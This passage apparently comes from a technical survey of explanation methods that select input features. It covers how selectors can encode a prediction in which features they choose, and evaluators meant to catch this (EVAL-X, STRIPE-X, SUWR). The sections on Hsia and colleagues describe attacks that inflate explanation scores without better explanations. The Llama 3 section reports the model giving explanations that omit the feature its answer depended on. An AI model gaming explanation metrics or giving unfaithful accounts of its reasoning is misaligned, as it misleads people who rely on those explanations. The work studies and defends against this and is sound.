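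REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because it trains its selector to score well under a model trained the same way as EVAL-X. A high EVAL-X score therefore shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that the explanations are good. REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X train on the same data with the same kind of masks, so they should make similar predictions from the same pixels. The 7-point gap between them suggests that the selector learned to exploit peculiarities of its own predictor that EVAL-X doesn't share.

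### Control-flow features

The correct features are known in Jethani and colleagues' three synthetic datasets, so selections can be checked there without EVAL-X. REAL-X selected the control-flow feature in 100% of cases on all three, while L2X, INVASE and BASE-X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

In the chest-pain example, REAL-X's predictor was trained on cardiac images from all kinds of patients, often with the troponin value hidden, so it can't infer the troponin result from the choice of test. Given the imaging alone, its prediction averages over patients for whom the imaging matters and patients for whom it doesn't. Adding troponin removes this uncertainty and improves the prediction, so training favors a selector that includes it.

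Ellinson and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times on data of the same design. REAL-X again found the control-flow feature every time, while INVASE found it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. They then added the missing feature to INVASE's results by hand. The share of relevant features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8% on every dataset, so this omission accounted for nearly all of INVASE's misses.

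REAL-X is thorough, but it also selects some irrelevant features. In the original experiment, these made up 10.7%, 6.3% and 2.6% of its selections on the three datasets, compared with 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.1% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that the predictor work with random subsets.

EVAL-X scores barely reflected the failure that this experiment was designed to reveal. On the first dataset, BASE-X left out the control-flow feature in 65% of cases, but its selections still gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 68.5%. REAL-X's selections, which always included that feature, gave 68.6%. AUROC separated the two slightly better, at 0.762 for BASE-X and 0.774 for REAL-X. Across all three datasets, no jointly trained selector lost more than 4.5 points when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor, and L2X's accuracy on the first dataset rose by 1.3 points. The labels in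 these datasets are noisy, which limits how far accuracy can fall, and the selected features still help predict the label without the control-flow feature that determines their relevance. Without a list of correct features, someone relying on the EVAL-X scores would probably have accepted all four methods.

### Two radiologists and 50 X-rays

For a realistic test, Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 chest X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health collection. About half showed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the rest were normal. Doctors diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest and by examining the heart's outline, so a good explanation should show where the edges of the heart and chest lie. The selectors chose blocks of pixels instead of single pixels.

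A model that saw the whole image was right 78.0% of the time. All four selectors came within four points of that with their own predictors, so those figures give a user no reason to prefer one over another. On EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to guessing, while REAL-X scored 70.3%.

Two radiologists then looked at 50 X-rays from the test set. For each X-ray, they saw the four methods' selections in random order and ranked them, with ties allowed, by whether each selection gave enough information to diagnose cardiomegaly. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, so it came first or tied for first almost every time. BASE-X averaged 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

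The ranking matters because the radiologists agreed with EVAL-X about which method was best, and their judgments didn't depend on how EVAL-X was trained. But they judged whether an explanation was plausible, and couldn't tell whether the model had used the parts of the image they were shown. A ranking also measures only relative quality, and L2X, INVASE and BASE-X were easy to beat because they often left out most of the heart's outline. With two radiologists and one disease, the study supports the fairly modest claim that a selector that can't encode the prediction in its selection is pushed towards parts of the image that specialists recognize as relevant.

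### When features overlap

Ellinson and colleagues found harder conditions for REAL-X in data on 30,000 credit-card customers. Many of the features were strongly correlated because they were amounts billed and paid in consecutive months. They replaced the real labels with labels generated by formulas, so they knew which features were relevant.

In one setting without a control-flow feature, INVASE found all the relevant features and selected no others. REAL-X found 49% of them, and 13% of its selections were irrelevant. In three settings where the customer's age was the control-flow feature, REAL-X found 63%, 79% and 48% of the relevant features, compared with 58%, 80% and 73% for INVASE, so REAL-X had largely lost its advantage from not encoding.

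Ellinson and colleagues point to the exponential number of subsets that REAL-X's predictor has to handle. The correlations may also contribute more directly. When coin flips hide the bill for May, a predictor learns to estimate it from the bills for April and June. The selector then loses little by showing April and leaving out May, and it may need one fewer feature. The test counts this as an error because the formula used May, even though April does predict the label. An evaluator of this kind measures how well the selected values predict the label, and when features overlap, many selections can predict it about equally well.

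### Inflating comprehensiveness without touching the explanations

Hsia and colleagues tested how far someone could raise the standard scores for text explanations without improving the explanations. They started with comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the explanation's words are removed. In front of the original model they placed a wrapper, a second model that recognizes whether an input is a complete review, an explanation by itself or a review with its explanation deleted. This is easy because a text missing its most telling words looks unlike a normal one. Complete reviews go to the original model, so predictions and explanations stay the same except when the wrapper occasionally misrecognizes a review. When the wrapper detects a review with its explanation deleted, it reports zero confidence in the predicted label. On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness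 from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights. For randomly chosen words, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best unmodified method achieved.

This trick fails against EVAL-X because the evaluator's owner trains the model, so the explainer's designer has no control over its output. To beat EVAL-X, the designer has to make the explainer choose features differently.

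### Choosing words that typify the label

Jethani and colleagues describe the sign of encoding as a sharp drop in accuracy from a method's own predictor to EVAL-X, but they don't say how large the drop must be. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at ten percentage points. Their sentiment classifier for film reviews was 92.5% accurate on 200 test reviews, so an explainer goes undetected if EVAL-X is at least 82.5% accurate on its selections.

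Their first attack needs no access to the evaluator. It first counts how often each word occurs in the positive and in the negative training reviews. For a new review, it queries the model only for its prediction, then selects the words in the review with the highest ratio of frequency under the predicted label to frequency under the other.

Suppose "masterpiece" occurs six times as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. If the model predicts "positive" for a review containing "hardly a masterpiece", the attack may well select "masterpiece", regardless of how the word functions in the sentence or whether the model used it.

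Hsia and colleagues count this as encoding because the explainer uses nothing from the model except the predicted label. The table shows the mean and spread of the selections' EVAL-X scores across five evaluators that differed only in their random seeds.

| Words selected | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% ± 6.4 |
| 5 | 77.6% ± 6.5 |
| 10 | 83.7% ± 5.4 |
| 20 | 89.4% ± 2.6 |
| 50 | 91.7% ± 1.2 |
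| 100 | 92.4% ± 0.2 |

With ten words, the attack passes by only about a point. Given the spread, some of the five evaluators probably detected it. With 100 words, EVAL-X is as accurate as the model with the full review, so there is no decline to detect.

EVAL-X did catch the shortest selections. One likely reason is that a ratio of frequencies favours rare words. An actor's name found in two positive reviews and no negative ones gets an extreme ratio but has little effect on an evaluator's prediction. In a longer list, words like "masterpiece" compensate for such names. Evaluators that agree about 100 words also disagree widely about one or five, which fits the worry about extrapolation.

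### Asking the evaluator

The second attack requires the exact parameters of EVAL-X. With them, the explainer can run EVAL-X on each word of the review separately and select any word for which it outputs the predicted label. Its prediction then always matches the model's, so the two accuracies are identical. The explanation is a single word, which needn't be one that a person would associate with the label. For a review that the model labels "positive", the word could be "Tuesday" if EVAL-X gives "positive" a slightly higher probability than "negative" for that word alone.

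An attacker without the parameters can train substitutes, because the training procedure is public and the data are the same reviews that trained the original model. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies with different random seeds, selected words by their combined vote, and tested the selections on a fifth. The vote also determined the final prediction, so the accuracy to compare against varies slightly. With one word, the attack's own accuracy was 89.0% and EVAL-X reached 84.0%, only five points lower. With ten words, EVAL-X reached 80.0% against the attack's 92.5%, a gap that counts as detection. With 50 words, EVAL-X reached 83.0% and the attack narrowly avoided detection. With 100 words, EVAL-X reached 91.0%.

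The results were less reliable with one copy of the evaluator instead of four. A single word scored 82.1% on average, but the score varied by 11 points between evaluators. A word that works on one evaluator may not work on another. Voting reduces this problem because a word that works on four evaluators usually works on a fifth, more likely because of its ordinary association with the label than because of a quirk of one network.

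REAL-X does something similar by gradual adjustment. It trains a predictor on coin-flip masks and then searches for features that lead this predictor to the right answer. It differs from the attack in intention and in target, since its selector learns from true labels and the attack works backwards from a prediction. But both reward a selection for making a model of the EVAL-X type predict the target label. Puli and colleagues later found that REAL-X encodes when it may select only one feature or one image patch.

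### What gets past the evaluator

EVAL-X detects arbitrary codes. If an explainer selected a period from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, EVAL-X would predict the label at about chance, because both marks appear in nearly all reviews. The same is true of a background pixel that stands for a seven. EVAL-X doesn't detect a code whose symbols already suggest the right label. "Masterpiece" does predict a positive review, and EVAL-X correctly scores it as predictive. The earlier explainer that selects "terrible" from a remark about somebody's day would pass for the same reason.

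How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to show evidence that supports the label, a list of ten words typical of positive reviews is enough, and Jethani and colleagues could reasonably say that EVAL-X works as intended. If it has to show how a model reached its decision, the list is worthless, because two models that classified the same review as positive for entirely different reasons would get the same ten words. Training EVAL-X on the model's predictions instead of the true labels wouldn't help, because the attacker could count words by predicted label just as easily.

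The selected words can mislead even when read as evidence. Suppose a long, mixed review contains ten strongly positive words and ten strongly negative ones, and the full text makes it 55% likely to be positive. The attack shows the ten positive words. If the full text had made the review slightly more likely to be negative, the attack would have shown the ten negative words instead. Either way, the review looks one-sided to the reader, and the prediction alone determines which side it seems to favour.

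Puli and colleagues proved that no encoding explanation can reach the best possible EVAL-X score when the score is average log-likelihood. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC instead, so the near-perfect accuracies they obtained don't conflict with the proof. Suppose that EVAL-X, given only the ten positive words, assigns a 95% probability to a positive review. Over many such reviews it would be right 55% of the time, the same as a model that read the full text. Its average log-likelihood, however, would be −1.38, compared with −0.69 for the full text, because EVAL-X would be very confident in the 45% of cases where it was wrong.

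The attacks have been tried only on one set of film reviews with two labels, where single words often indicate sentiment. A single pixel gives far less information about a digit, and there are ten digits to distinguish, so the same approach would probably need more features on images. Hsia and colleagues do not answer that question.

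## STRIPE-X: a definition of encoding and a score that penalizes it

Hsia and colleagues say an explanation encodes a prediction if the explainer made the explanation from the predicted label without any other access to the model. This rule is hard to apply without knowing how the explainer works internally. It also misses some of the earlier examples, such as the selector that shows a cardiac image or a chest X-ray but hides the troponin result, because that selector never uses a predicted label. Puli and colleagues propose a definition that depends only on the explanations and the data. They use it to build STRIPE-X, short for "strongly information-penalized evaluator", which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score.

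### What the selection adds to the values

Write v for a set of features and x_v for their values. The indicator E_v equals 1 if the explainer selects exactly the set v, and 0 if it selects anything else. An explainer encodes if, for some explanations that occur with more than zero probability,

y and E_v are dependent, given x_v = a

Here y is the label and a stands for the values shown. In other words, someone who already knew the values would still learn something about the label from hearing that the explainer chose them. In the pneumonia example, half of the patients who are 178 cm tall have pneumonia, but 90% of those whose height the explainer selected have it.

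Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. The selected values must leave some doubt about whether the explainer would select those features, and the selection must change the odds of the label. An explainer that always selects the same features fails the first condition, so it can't encode, even if those features are useless. An explainer that uses irrelevant noise to choose between two features fails the second, because its choice, though unpredictable, gives no information about the label.

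If an explainer doesn't encode, the explanation predicts the label exactly as well as the selected values do. Puli and colleagues call this "what you see is what you get". The reader can judge how well the values predict the label without knowing how the explainer chose them.

### Three types of encoding

The definition covers the examples from earlier work, which Puli and colleagues sort into three types.

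In position-based encoding, the location of the selected features identifies the label, even if their values give no information about it. The single background pixel is one example, and height and hair colour are another.

In prediction-based encoding, the explainer uses the whole input to work out which label is more likely, then selects the feature that on its own makes that label look most probable. It can therefore select "terrible" to explain a negative film review even when the word describes somebody's day. Many reviews contain "terrible" without having it selected, so a reader can infer from its selection, but not from the word alone, that the review as a whole is negative.

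In marginal encoding, a control-flow feature determines which other features the explainer shows, but the explainer omits the control-flow feature itself, as in the troponin example.

An explainer can encode even when no training rewards encoding. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based model with three inputs, where the third determines whether the first or the second sets the odds of the label. With suitable parameters, the model's predictions come arbitrarily close to the best possible. The model attends to the first or second input depending on the third. Using the input with the highest attention as the explanation therefore produces marginal encoding, even though the model has learned the task correctly.

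### Three bits

Puli and colleagues use a tiny dataset to compare evaluations. The input consists of three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9 and 1 − a otherwise. If c = 0, y depends on b in the same way. The bit c corresponds to troponin.

The encoding explainer shows only the bit that y copies, which is a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Given only that a = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if y copies a) and 0.5 (if y copies b). The explainer encodes because also knowing that it showed a implies that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

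The hidden bit also makes the explanations puzzling to compare. If two inputs both have a = 0 and b = 1, the explainer shows "b = 1" for the one with c = 0 and "a = 0" for the one with c = 1, and neither explanation accounts for the difference.

An evaluation weakly detects encoding if no encoding explainer can reach the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explainer scores above every encoding one. Strong detection matters because people usually want short explanations, and a limit on length can make the best possible score unattainable. An encoding explainer could then score highest under an evaluation that only weakly detects encoding.

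ROAR and FRESH, which delete the selected features and check how badly the rest predicts the label, fail even the weak test. When c = 1, the encoding explainer selects a, and deleting it leaves b and c. The label came from a, so b and c leave the odds at 50–50. When c = 0, the explainer selects b, and the remaining a and c also leave the odds at 50–50. In both cases the remaining features predict the label no better than an empty input would, so both methods give this explainer the best possible score. ROAR can detect the height-and-hair-colour explainer, but not one that selects the evidence and omits a control-flow feature that is useless without it.

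EVAL-X, which learns from randomly masked inputs what the selected values alone predict, does better. Its log-likelihood score is

EVAL-X = E[ log q(y | x_v = a) ]

where the average runs over cases with their explanations and true labels, and q is the probability of the label given the values. The calculation for the encoding explainer is short. The shown bit matches the label 90% of the time, and EVAL-X gives a matching label a probability of 0.7, so the score is 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.441. An explainer that always shows a is right only 70% of the time with the same stated probabilities, which gives −0.611. The table adds the other two cases, along with the encoding penalty and STRIPE-X score explained below.

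| Explanation | EVAL-X | Encoding penalty | STRIPE-X, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Only the copied bit | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always c | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

The full explanation scores highest on EVAL-X, and showing c together with the copied bit would score just as well. More generally, Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that no explainer with the best possible EVAL-X score encodes. An explainer falls short of the best score by the average distance between the label predictions made from the selected values and those made from the whole input. If that distance is zero, the selected values contain all the input's information about the label, so knowing which values were selected adds none.

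But EVAL-X is only a weak detector, since it ranks the encoding explainer above two explainers that don't encode. When explanations are limited to one bit, the encoding explainer has the highest EVAL-X score of all. When c = 1, showing a scores −0.441 on average and showing c scores −0.693. Showing b scores −0.441 if a and b agree and −1.119 if they differ, so no other one-bit choice scores higher than the copied bit.

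### Subtracting the information in the selection

STRIPE-X adds a second term:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ, where φ = E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v = a) ]

The symbol I stands for mutual information, so φ measures how much information the selection and the label share once the values are known. Puli and colleagues call φ the ENCODE-METER. It is zero exactly when the explainer doesn't encode. The weight α sets how heavily the score penalizes encoding.

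For the copied bit, φ is how much the label's entropy drops on learning whether the explainer selected a. Given a = 1, the label's probability is 0.7 and its entropy is 0.611. Learning whether the explainer selected a splits these cases in half. The probability is 0.9 in one half and 0.5 in the other, giving entropies of 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509. φ is therefore 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102, and by symmetry it is the same for every explanation this explainer gives. Any weight on φ above about 1.7 ranks the copied bit below "always a", and any weight above about 2.5 ranks it last.

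Theorem 2 generalizes this. If an explainer doesn't encode, predicting the label from the values it shows is on average at least as good as predicting from the overall odds alone, so its score never falls below −H(y), the score of someone who knows only those odds. An encoding explainer has a positive penalty, and a large enough weight on that penalty brings its score below −H(y), which is −0.69 for a label split evenly between two classes. A STRIPE-X score below −H(y) is therefore a sign of encoding at any weight, if the estimates are accurate. A higher score doesn't rule out encoding, because the weight may have been too small.

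### Estimating the penalty

Calculating φ on real data requires measuring how much a selection depends on the label. Puli and colleagues do this by measuring how much the label helps to predict the selection. Because mutual information is symmetric, this equals how much the selection helps to predict the label.

After training EVAL-X, STRIPE-X runs the explainer on the data and records the mask chosen for each case. It then trains a second classifier to predict that choice from the values inside a given mask and an extra input, which contains either the true label or a blank. For each explanation, STRIPE-X draws likely labels from EVAL-X and compares the classifier's predictions with the label filled in and with it blank. The penalty is the average divergence between these predictions.

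In the three-bit example, suppose the classifier sees a = 1. Without the label, the chance that the explainer chose to show a is 50%. The chance rises to 64% if y = 1 and falls to 17% if y = 0. If the explainer always showed a, the chance would be 100% in every case and the penalty would be zero.

This procedure requires a new classifier for each explainer. A second procedure instead uses a generative model to produce complete inputs consistent with the shown values and a given label. Rerunning the explainer on these inputs shows how often it would select the same features. The difficulty then is building a generative model good enough to trust.

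### Dogs and cats

For a test on images, Puli and colleagues assembled pictures from four patches. The left side is blue or red, and the right side has two photographs, one above the other, each showing a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the label indicates whether the top animal is a dog, and if it is red, whether the bottom one is. The colour and the two photographs are independent of each other.

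The table compares five explainers. The optimal one shows the colour and the animal that decides the label, and the fixed one always shows the bottom animal. Neither of these encodes, but the other three do. The position-based explainer shows the upper or lower colour patch depending on the predicted label. The prediction-based one shows whichever patch best reproduces the full prediction, and the marginal one shows the deciding animal without the colour. Higher scores are better in every column.

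| Explainer | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Fixed | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives the prediction-based and marginal explainers the same score as the optimal one. EVAL-X ranks both below the optimal explainer but above the fixed one. STRIPE-X, with a weight of 20, is the only score of the three that ranks all the encoding explainers last.

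The marginal explainer fell only slightly below −0.69, though. Its two scores imply an estimated penalty of only 0.023. The task has the same structure as the three-bit example, and the EVAL-X scores are close to those for three bits, probably because the network is unsure about some of the animals. The true penalty should then be around 0.1, or about 0.2 if the network recognized every animal. So the second classifier seems to have missed most of the encoding, and the high weight compensated for this. With a weight of 10, the marginal explainer would have scored about −0.64 and looked acceptable.

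Puli and colleagues used the same weight in all their experiments because it ranked known encoding explainers below known non-encoding ones. Calibrating the score this way is reasonable, but it means these experiments don't show how the weight would perform on an unfamiliar kind of data.

### REAL-X under a tight limit

Puli and colleagues also tested REAL-X, the selector whose predictor trains on random masks. They limited it to one feature on two simulated datasets built like the three-bit example, and to one patch on the animal pictures. It made the same selection as the marginal explainer for at least 80% of the simulated inputs and for all of the pictures. Its STRIPE-X score was below −0.69 in all these tests.

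This happens even when training succeeds, because REAL-X is trained to find the selection that scores best under a model of the EVAL-X type, and when only one feature can be selected, that is the copied bit. Random masks prevent the predictor from learning what a selection means, but the selector can still use a hidden feature to decide what to show.

Ellinson and colleagues, who let the number of features vary, found that REAL-X always kept the control-flow feature. The two results are consistent once we account for the penalty on each selected feature. In the three-bit example, adding c to the copied bit raises the score from −0.441 to −0.325, so a selector will include c if the penalty per feature is below 0.116 and leave it out if the penalty is higher. Whether REAL-X encodes therefore depends on how strongly the user penalizes longer explanations.

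Later papers still describe REAL-X as a solution without this qualification. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) presents REAL-X's random masking as a way to avoid encoding predictions in the mask. Ellinson and colleagues (2026) list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage and don't cite Puli and colleagues. The description was accurate in their experiments, but it would mislead someone who used REAL-X to find the single most important part of an image.

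Vandenhirtz and Vogt's method, P2P, selects whole regions of an image instead of pixels, which makes the selections easier to read. But it trains its selector and classifier on one loss, using the selector's masks, and the choice of regions can carry a code just as the choice of pixels can. They check whether the selected regions overlap with the object. Overlap is useful evidence against a code in the background, but it wouldn't reveal marginal encoding, where the selected part is relevant but something outside the selection determines that it is.

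### Llama 3's explanations of film reviews

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each describing "my day" with one adjective and "the movie" with another. A second sentence either ended the review ("that is it") or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. This sentence is the control-flow feature, because it determines which adjective describes the movie.

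The prompt asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words that explained it. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, it gave only "hollow" as the explanation, and it gave only "resplendent" when the second sentence reversed the adjectives. On more than 70% of the data, it picked the adjective that described the film and left out the sentence that showed which adjective to pick.

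To keep the number of masks manageable, the evaluation used only the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the reviews. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, which is above −0.69, so EVAL-X alone would not have indicated a problem. The estimated penalty was 0.114, so with a weight of 20, STRIPE-X came to −2.78, far below −0.69. Any weight above about 1.7 would have put STRIPE-X below −0.69.

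Puli and colleagues stress that the model encoded despite a prompt meant to prevent it. They did tell the model to give all the words it had looked at, but in the sentence before, they told it to give as few words as possible, and the two requests conflict. A person given the same instructions might well answer "hollow" too. The experiment shows that a brief explanation from a language model can leave out a feature that the answer depends on, and that STRIPE-X can detect this. It is weaker evidence that clear instructions wouldn't help, because Puli and colleagues report only one prompt. They suggest searching over prompts, or fine-tuning a model with STRIPE-X as a guide.

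They also note that some researchers use explanations from large models to train smaller ones. If the large model's explanations never mention the second sentence, a smaller model may learn to ignore it.

### How the theorem fits with the earlier attack

Theorem 1 rules out encoding in explanations with the best possible EVAL-X score, yet Hsia and colleagues got near-perfect EVAL-X results by choosing words to match a prediction. Both results are right, because the attack doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

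The theorem concerns log-likelihood, while the attack targeted accuracy and AUROC, which don't reflect the error in EVAL-X's probabilities. In the three-bit example, EVAL-X gives the copied bit a probability of 0.7 where the full explanation would justify 0.9, but the predicted label is the same either way. Both explanations therefore have an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.9. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in their simulations. The prediction-based explainer, the marginal explainer and REAL-X all matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC, so EVAL-X isn't even a weak detector of encoding when used with those measures.

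The theorem also assumes that EVAL-X outputs the true probabilities, while a real evaluator has to estimate them. In an extreme example from Puli and colleagues, the label depends on two bits, and the input also contains two features of pure noise. A badly trained evaluator predicts label 1 with probability 1 when given only the first noise feature, and label 0 with probability 1 when given only the second. An explainer can then get a perfect score by showing the first noise feature when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0. Hsia and colleagues' second attack, which searches for any word that makes EVAL-X output the right label, exploits errors of this kind.

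Finally, Theorem 1 applies only to explainers that reach the best possible score with no limit on the number of features. It does not cover explainers that come close to that score. Hsia and colleagues, by contrast, fixed the number of words and treated any drop of less than ten percentage points as a pass.

The two papers also define encoding differently, and no choice of metric will resolve that. Suppose a list of 100 words, chosen using only the predicted label, predicts the true label with the same accuracy and probabilities as the full review. The list doesn't encode under Puli and colleagues' definition, because knowing which words were selected adds no information about the true label beyond the words themselves. It does encode under Hsia and colleagues' definition, so a good STRIPE-X score doesn't show that an explanation reflects how a particular model reached its answer.

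### Many masks

Theorem 2 guarantees that some weight will rank an encoding explainer below the non-encoding ones, but that weight depends on the explainer. The smaller the explainer's penalty, the larger the weight must be, so no single weight works for every explainer.

The penalty can be small even when the selection reveals a lot, because φ considers one mask at a time. In a version of the three-bit example with 100 added irrelevant features and a record number unrelated to the label, the explainer shows the copied bit as before, plus one irrelevant feature chosen by the last two digits of the record number. A reader who knows the rule can still infer c every time, and the EVAL-X score is still −0.441. But the chance that the explainer selects any particular pair of features is now 0.5% instead of 50%. E_v is almost always 0, so it shares very little information with the label, and the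 penalty falls from 0.102 to about 0.0006. With a weight of 20, the STRIPE-X score is −0.45, well above "always a". The weight would have to exceed 400 to rank this explainer last.

Real selectors can spread a code this way without anyone intending it. A selector that keeps dozens of an image's 784 pixels, or ten words from a long review, may rarely produce the same mask twice, so the second classifier would have few examples of each mask to learn from. Puli and colleagues experimented with explainers that chose from only a handful of masks, and they didn't try STRIPE-X on Hsia and colleagues' word lists.

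The older comparison between EVAL-X and a predictor trained on the selections works better in this example, provided it uses log-likelihoods instead of accuracies. A predictor that has learned the code scores −0.325 regardless of the number of masks, compared with −0.441 for EVAL-X. The gap of 0.116 would be zero for an explainer that didn't encode. However, the test depends on the predictor learning the code, and with many masks it may not.

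### Estimation errors and the value of a ranking

STRIPE-X depends on two trained models, and errors in either can change the result. The optimal explainer for the animal pictures has a true penalty of zero, but its estimated penalty was about 0.002, which lowered its score by 0.04 after weighting. An error of 0.018 would have put its score below −0.69 and made it look like an encoder. Raising the weight to catch weak encoding makes such false positives more likely.

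The EVAL-X part of the score can also be inaccurate. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath report that, in an experiment on retina photographs, small explanations scored higher than the full image. Puli and colleagues attribute this to misestimation. They suggest that better-calibrated models and training methods that discourage shortcuts might help.

Even with perfect estimates, strong detection may not be the right goal. It requires every non-encoding explainer to score higher than every encoding one, so "always c", which gives no information about the label, has to beat the copied bit. For the film reviews, an explainer that always selected the word "day" would have to rank above one that selected "hollow". A reader who wants a quick reason for the verdict would surely prefer "hollow". The ranking makes more sense for a reader who will act on the explanation, such as a doctor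 deciding which tests to order, because a useless explanation is easier to recognize than one that omits the deciding test. Looking at the EVAL-X score and the penalty separately is probably better than relying on their weighted sum.

The definition also applies only to explanations that select parts of an input. Puli and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "Eileen Gu" when asked who won the ski halfpipe at the X Games three years after her debut in 2021. An explainer could select the phrases about the event and the date without encoding anything, and the reader would still not know how the model got from them to the name. A written explanation could add that three years after 2021 is 2024 and that Gu won that year. But it would have no mask, so neither E_v nor the penalty would apply to it. Puli and colleagues leave extending them to written explanations to future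 work.

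## SUWR, Hide-and-Seek and Merlin-Arthur: selectors designed not to leak

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X evaluate explanations that a selector has already produced. A user who discovers a code this way still has no good explanation, so some researchers have tried to build selectors that can't develop a code. They either restrict the selector's input or change the training so that the predictor isn't rewarded for relying on a code.

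### What a selection may depend on

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, begin with two definitions. Write v for the set of features that the selector shows and x_v for their values. A selector is free of label leakage if

p(y | x_v) = p(y | x_v, the selector chose v)

and free of feature leakage if

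p(hidden values | x_v) = p(hidden values | x_v, the selector chose v)

for every selection it can make. The first equation fails exactly when the selector encodes in the sense of Puli and colleagues, so "label leakage" here has nothing to do with explainers that see the true label. The second equation is new. It requires that the choice of features reveal nothing about the features left out.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that both equations hold if and only if the probability of choosing v depends on x_v alone, so changing a hidden value or the label must not change it. The proof uses the fact that independence is symmetric, so if the choice gives no information about the hidden values, they give none about the choice. Two inputs with the same x_v but different probabilities of choosing v are enough to show that a selector leaks.

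Their smallest example has two independent fair bits, and the label y is their sum.

| x₁ | x₂ | What the selector shows | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector shows three of the eight values, so it hides 62.5% of them. But each row looks different to the reader, so the reader can work out both bits and the label with 100% accuracy. By itself, the value x₁ = 1 leaves the sum equally likely to be 1 or 2. The selector breaks the condition because it shows x₁ alone for the input (1, 1) but not for (1, 0), although x₁ is 1 in both. A selector that obeys the condition has to show both bits every time for the reader to predict the sum perfectly.

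### Revealing features one at a time

The condition is awkward to build into a network. Even if a network scores every possible mask using only the values inside it, dividing the scores by their total to get probabilities causes a leak, because the total includes the scores of all the other masks, which depend on the hidden values.

Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid this with SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion". It works as follows.

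1. Every feature starts out hidden.
2. A network looks at the values revealed so far and computes a probability of stopping. A random draw settles whether to stop.
3. If the process continues, the network uses the same revealed values to pick one or more further features to reveal.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the process stops or reaches a maximum number of rounds, T. The predictor then labels the case from the revealed features.

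SUWR makes its first choice before any feature has been revealed, so that choice follows the same probabilities for every input. Each later choice depends only on features already in the explanation, and SUWR never removes a feature. The probability of ending with a given set therefore depends only on values inside that set, which is the condition for no leakage. If SUWR could remove features, it could use a patient's troponin to choose between the cardiac image and the chest X-ray, then drop the troponin from the explanation. Instead, the troponin stays in the explanation, where the doctor can see it.

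One example is the label y = x₁ AND x₂, again with fair bits. SUWR can reveal x₁ first. If x₁ is 0, the label must be 0 and SUWR stops. If x₁ is 1, it also reveals x₂. The prediction is always right, and the explanation contains an average of 1.5 features, one when x₁ is 0 and two when x₁ is 1. Whether SUWR reveals x₂ depends only on x₁, which is already shown, so the selection adds no information beyond the revealed values.

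In the three-bit example from the discussion of STRIPE-X, where c determines whether the label copies a or b, SUWR can reveal c and then the bit that the label copies, which scores as well as showing all three bits. If the user allows only one feature, SUWR has to choose it before seeing anything, so it can do no better than always showing a. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that when every combination of feature values can occur, any leak-free selector limited to one feature must choose it without regard to the input. On such data, therefore, no leak-free explanation can name the single most important feature of each case.

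This guarantee does not restrict training. The predictor can adapt to the selector to any degree, because the masks contain no extra information to learn. Oosterhuis and colleagues train the selector and predictor together. They sample a full sequence of T reveals for each case, compute the loss after every reveal, and weight each loss by the probability that the process would have stopped there.

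### Where the condition is stricter than it needs to be

A different selector for the AND example shows only x₁ when x₁ is 0, only x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and both bits when both are 1. It also predicts perfectly and uses 1.25 features on average. It has feature leakage, since a reader who sees only x₂ = 0 can infer that x₁ is 1. But it has no label leakage, because a single 0 proves that the label is 0. It would not count as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, and its explanations are true and complete reasons for the answer.

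Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that preventing label leakage without also preventing feature leakage seems infeasible, because features and labels are correlated. The AND example shows that a selector can leak features without leaking the label. Banning both kinds of leakage here raises the average number of selected features by a quarter, to 1.5, the lowest average any selector can reach under the stricter rule. But the algorithm can enforce that rule by construction, without estimating how the label depends on every possible selection.

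SUWR can also miss selections that meet even the strict condition. Suppose exactly one of three boxes on a form is ticked. Showing only the ticked box leaks nothing, because its value already implies that the other two are empty. SUWR has to open the boxes in some order and keep the empty ones it opens, so it needs 5/3 boxes on average to identify the ticked one. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR covers every leak-free selector when all combinations of values are possible, but give a full argument only for problems with two binary features.

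### How SUWR performs

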